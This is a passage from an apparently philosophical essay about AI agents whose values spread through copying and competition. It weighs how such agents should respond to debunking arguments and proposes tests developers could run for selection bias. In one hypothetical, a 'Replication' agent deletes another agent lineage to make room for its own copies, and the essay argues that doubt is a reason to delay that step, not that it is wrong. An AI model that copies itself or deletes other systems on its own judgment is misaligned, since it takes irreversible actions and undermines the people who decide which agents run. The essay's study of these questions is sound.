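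Inaction isn't always safe either. Dale and Saad give the examples of combat and driving on a motorway, where waiting for a vote could be fatal. A parliament that needs unanimity would also leave hens in their cages if one member didn't care about them.

Competition would add another difficulty, which Dale and Saad don't discuss. If each agent had a vote, the lineage that copied itself fastest would soon control the parliament. With the copying rates used earlier, Replication would hold 87% of the votes after 100 rounds. Giving each lineage one seat would prevent this, as long as a lineage could not gain seats by splitting in two. People would also have to choose the members by some criterion other than market success, or competition would still shape which values the parliament represented.

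### What should an agent do when it learns where its values came from?

A Welfare agent might learn from the logs that its value spread because customers liked considerate assistants. It could then keep the value, become less confident in it, or look for independent evidence.

Vavova's dilemma supports keeping the value, since the agent needs moral assumptions to tell whether what customers rewarded differs from what is right. A constructivist agent could also keep its value after checking that it fits with the rest of what the agent cares about. But a Replication agent could do the same, so an agent's refusal to change isn't evidence that the agent is right.

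On Koon's view, the agent should become less confident, because its beliefs should match the evidence about its own reliability, but this need not change what it does. Suppose it can spare a hen 10 units of pain by reducing a customer's well-being by 2 units. If it is certain that the customer's well-being matters, it should help the hen as long as it is more than 20% confident that the hen's pain matters as much. An argument that casts doubt only on concern for animals might lower its confidence below 20%. But an argument that casts equal doubt on whether the hen's pain and the customer's well-being matter would not change the comparison, so the agent should still help the hen.

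Doubt gives an agent more reason to avoid actions it can't undo. A Replication agent that is only half sure its copies are good loses little by waiting a month before deleting another lineage to make room for them. If it deletes the lineage and then changes its mind, it may be unable to bring the lineage back.

Looking for independent evidence is the best of the three choices where such evidence exists. An agent can check its factual beliefs, have someone test its reasoning for bias, and ask whether lineages that gain nothing from a value accept it anyway. Philosophers disagree about whether this could ever be enough. McKay's *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking* defends the debunking argument against the reply that people can save their moral knowledge by reflecting rationally. Even an agent that can't complete the search should let someone else choose some of the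 arguments it considers, because of the danger of value tampering.

Competition could also affect how agents respond to debunking arguments. Suppose half the Welfare agents accept an argument against caring about hens, stop spending resources on them and leave 5% more copies per round than the other half. If descendants respond as their ancestors did, about 92% of the combined group will accept the argument after 50 rounds. Acceptance would spread at the same rate whether the argument was good or bad, as long as it saved the agents the same resources.

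Developers could test for this bias by giving agents two debunking arguments with equally strong evidence, one against a value that leads to fewer copies of them and one against a value that leads to more. Agents that accept only the first argument are probably responding to how the values affect their number of copies. While people still decide which agents to copy, they can run this test before each round of copying and archive earlier agents in case they need to reverse a change.
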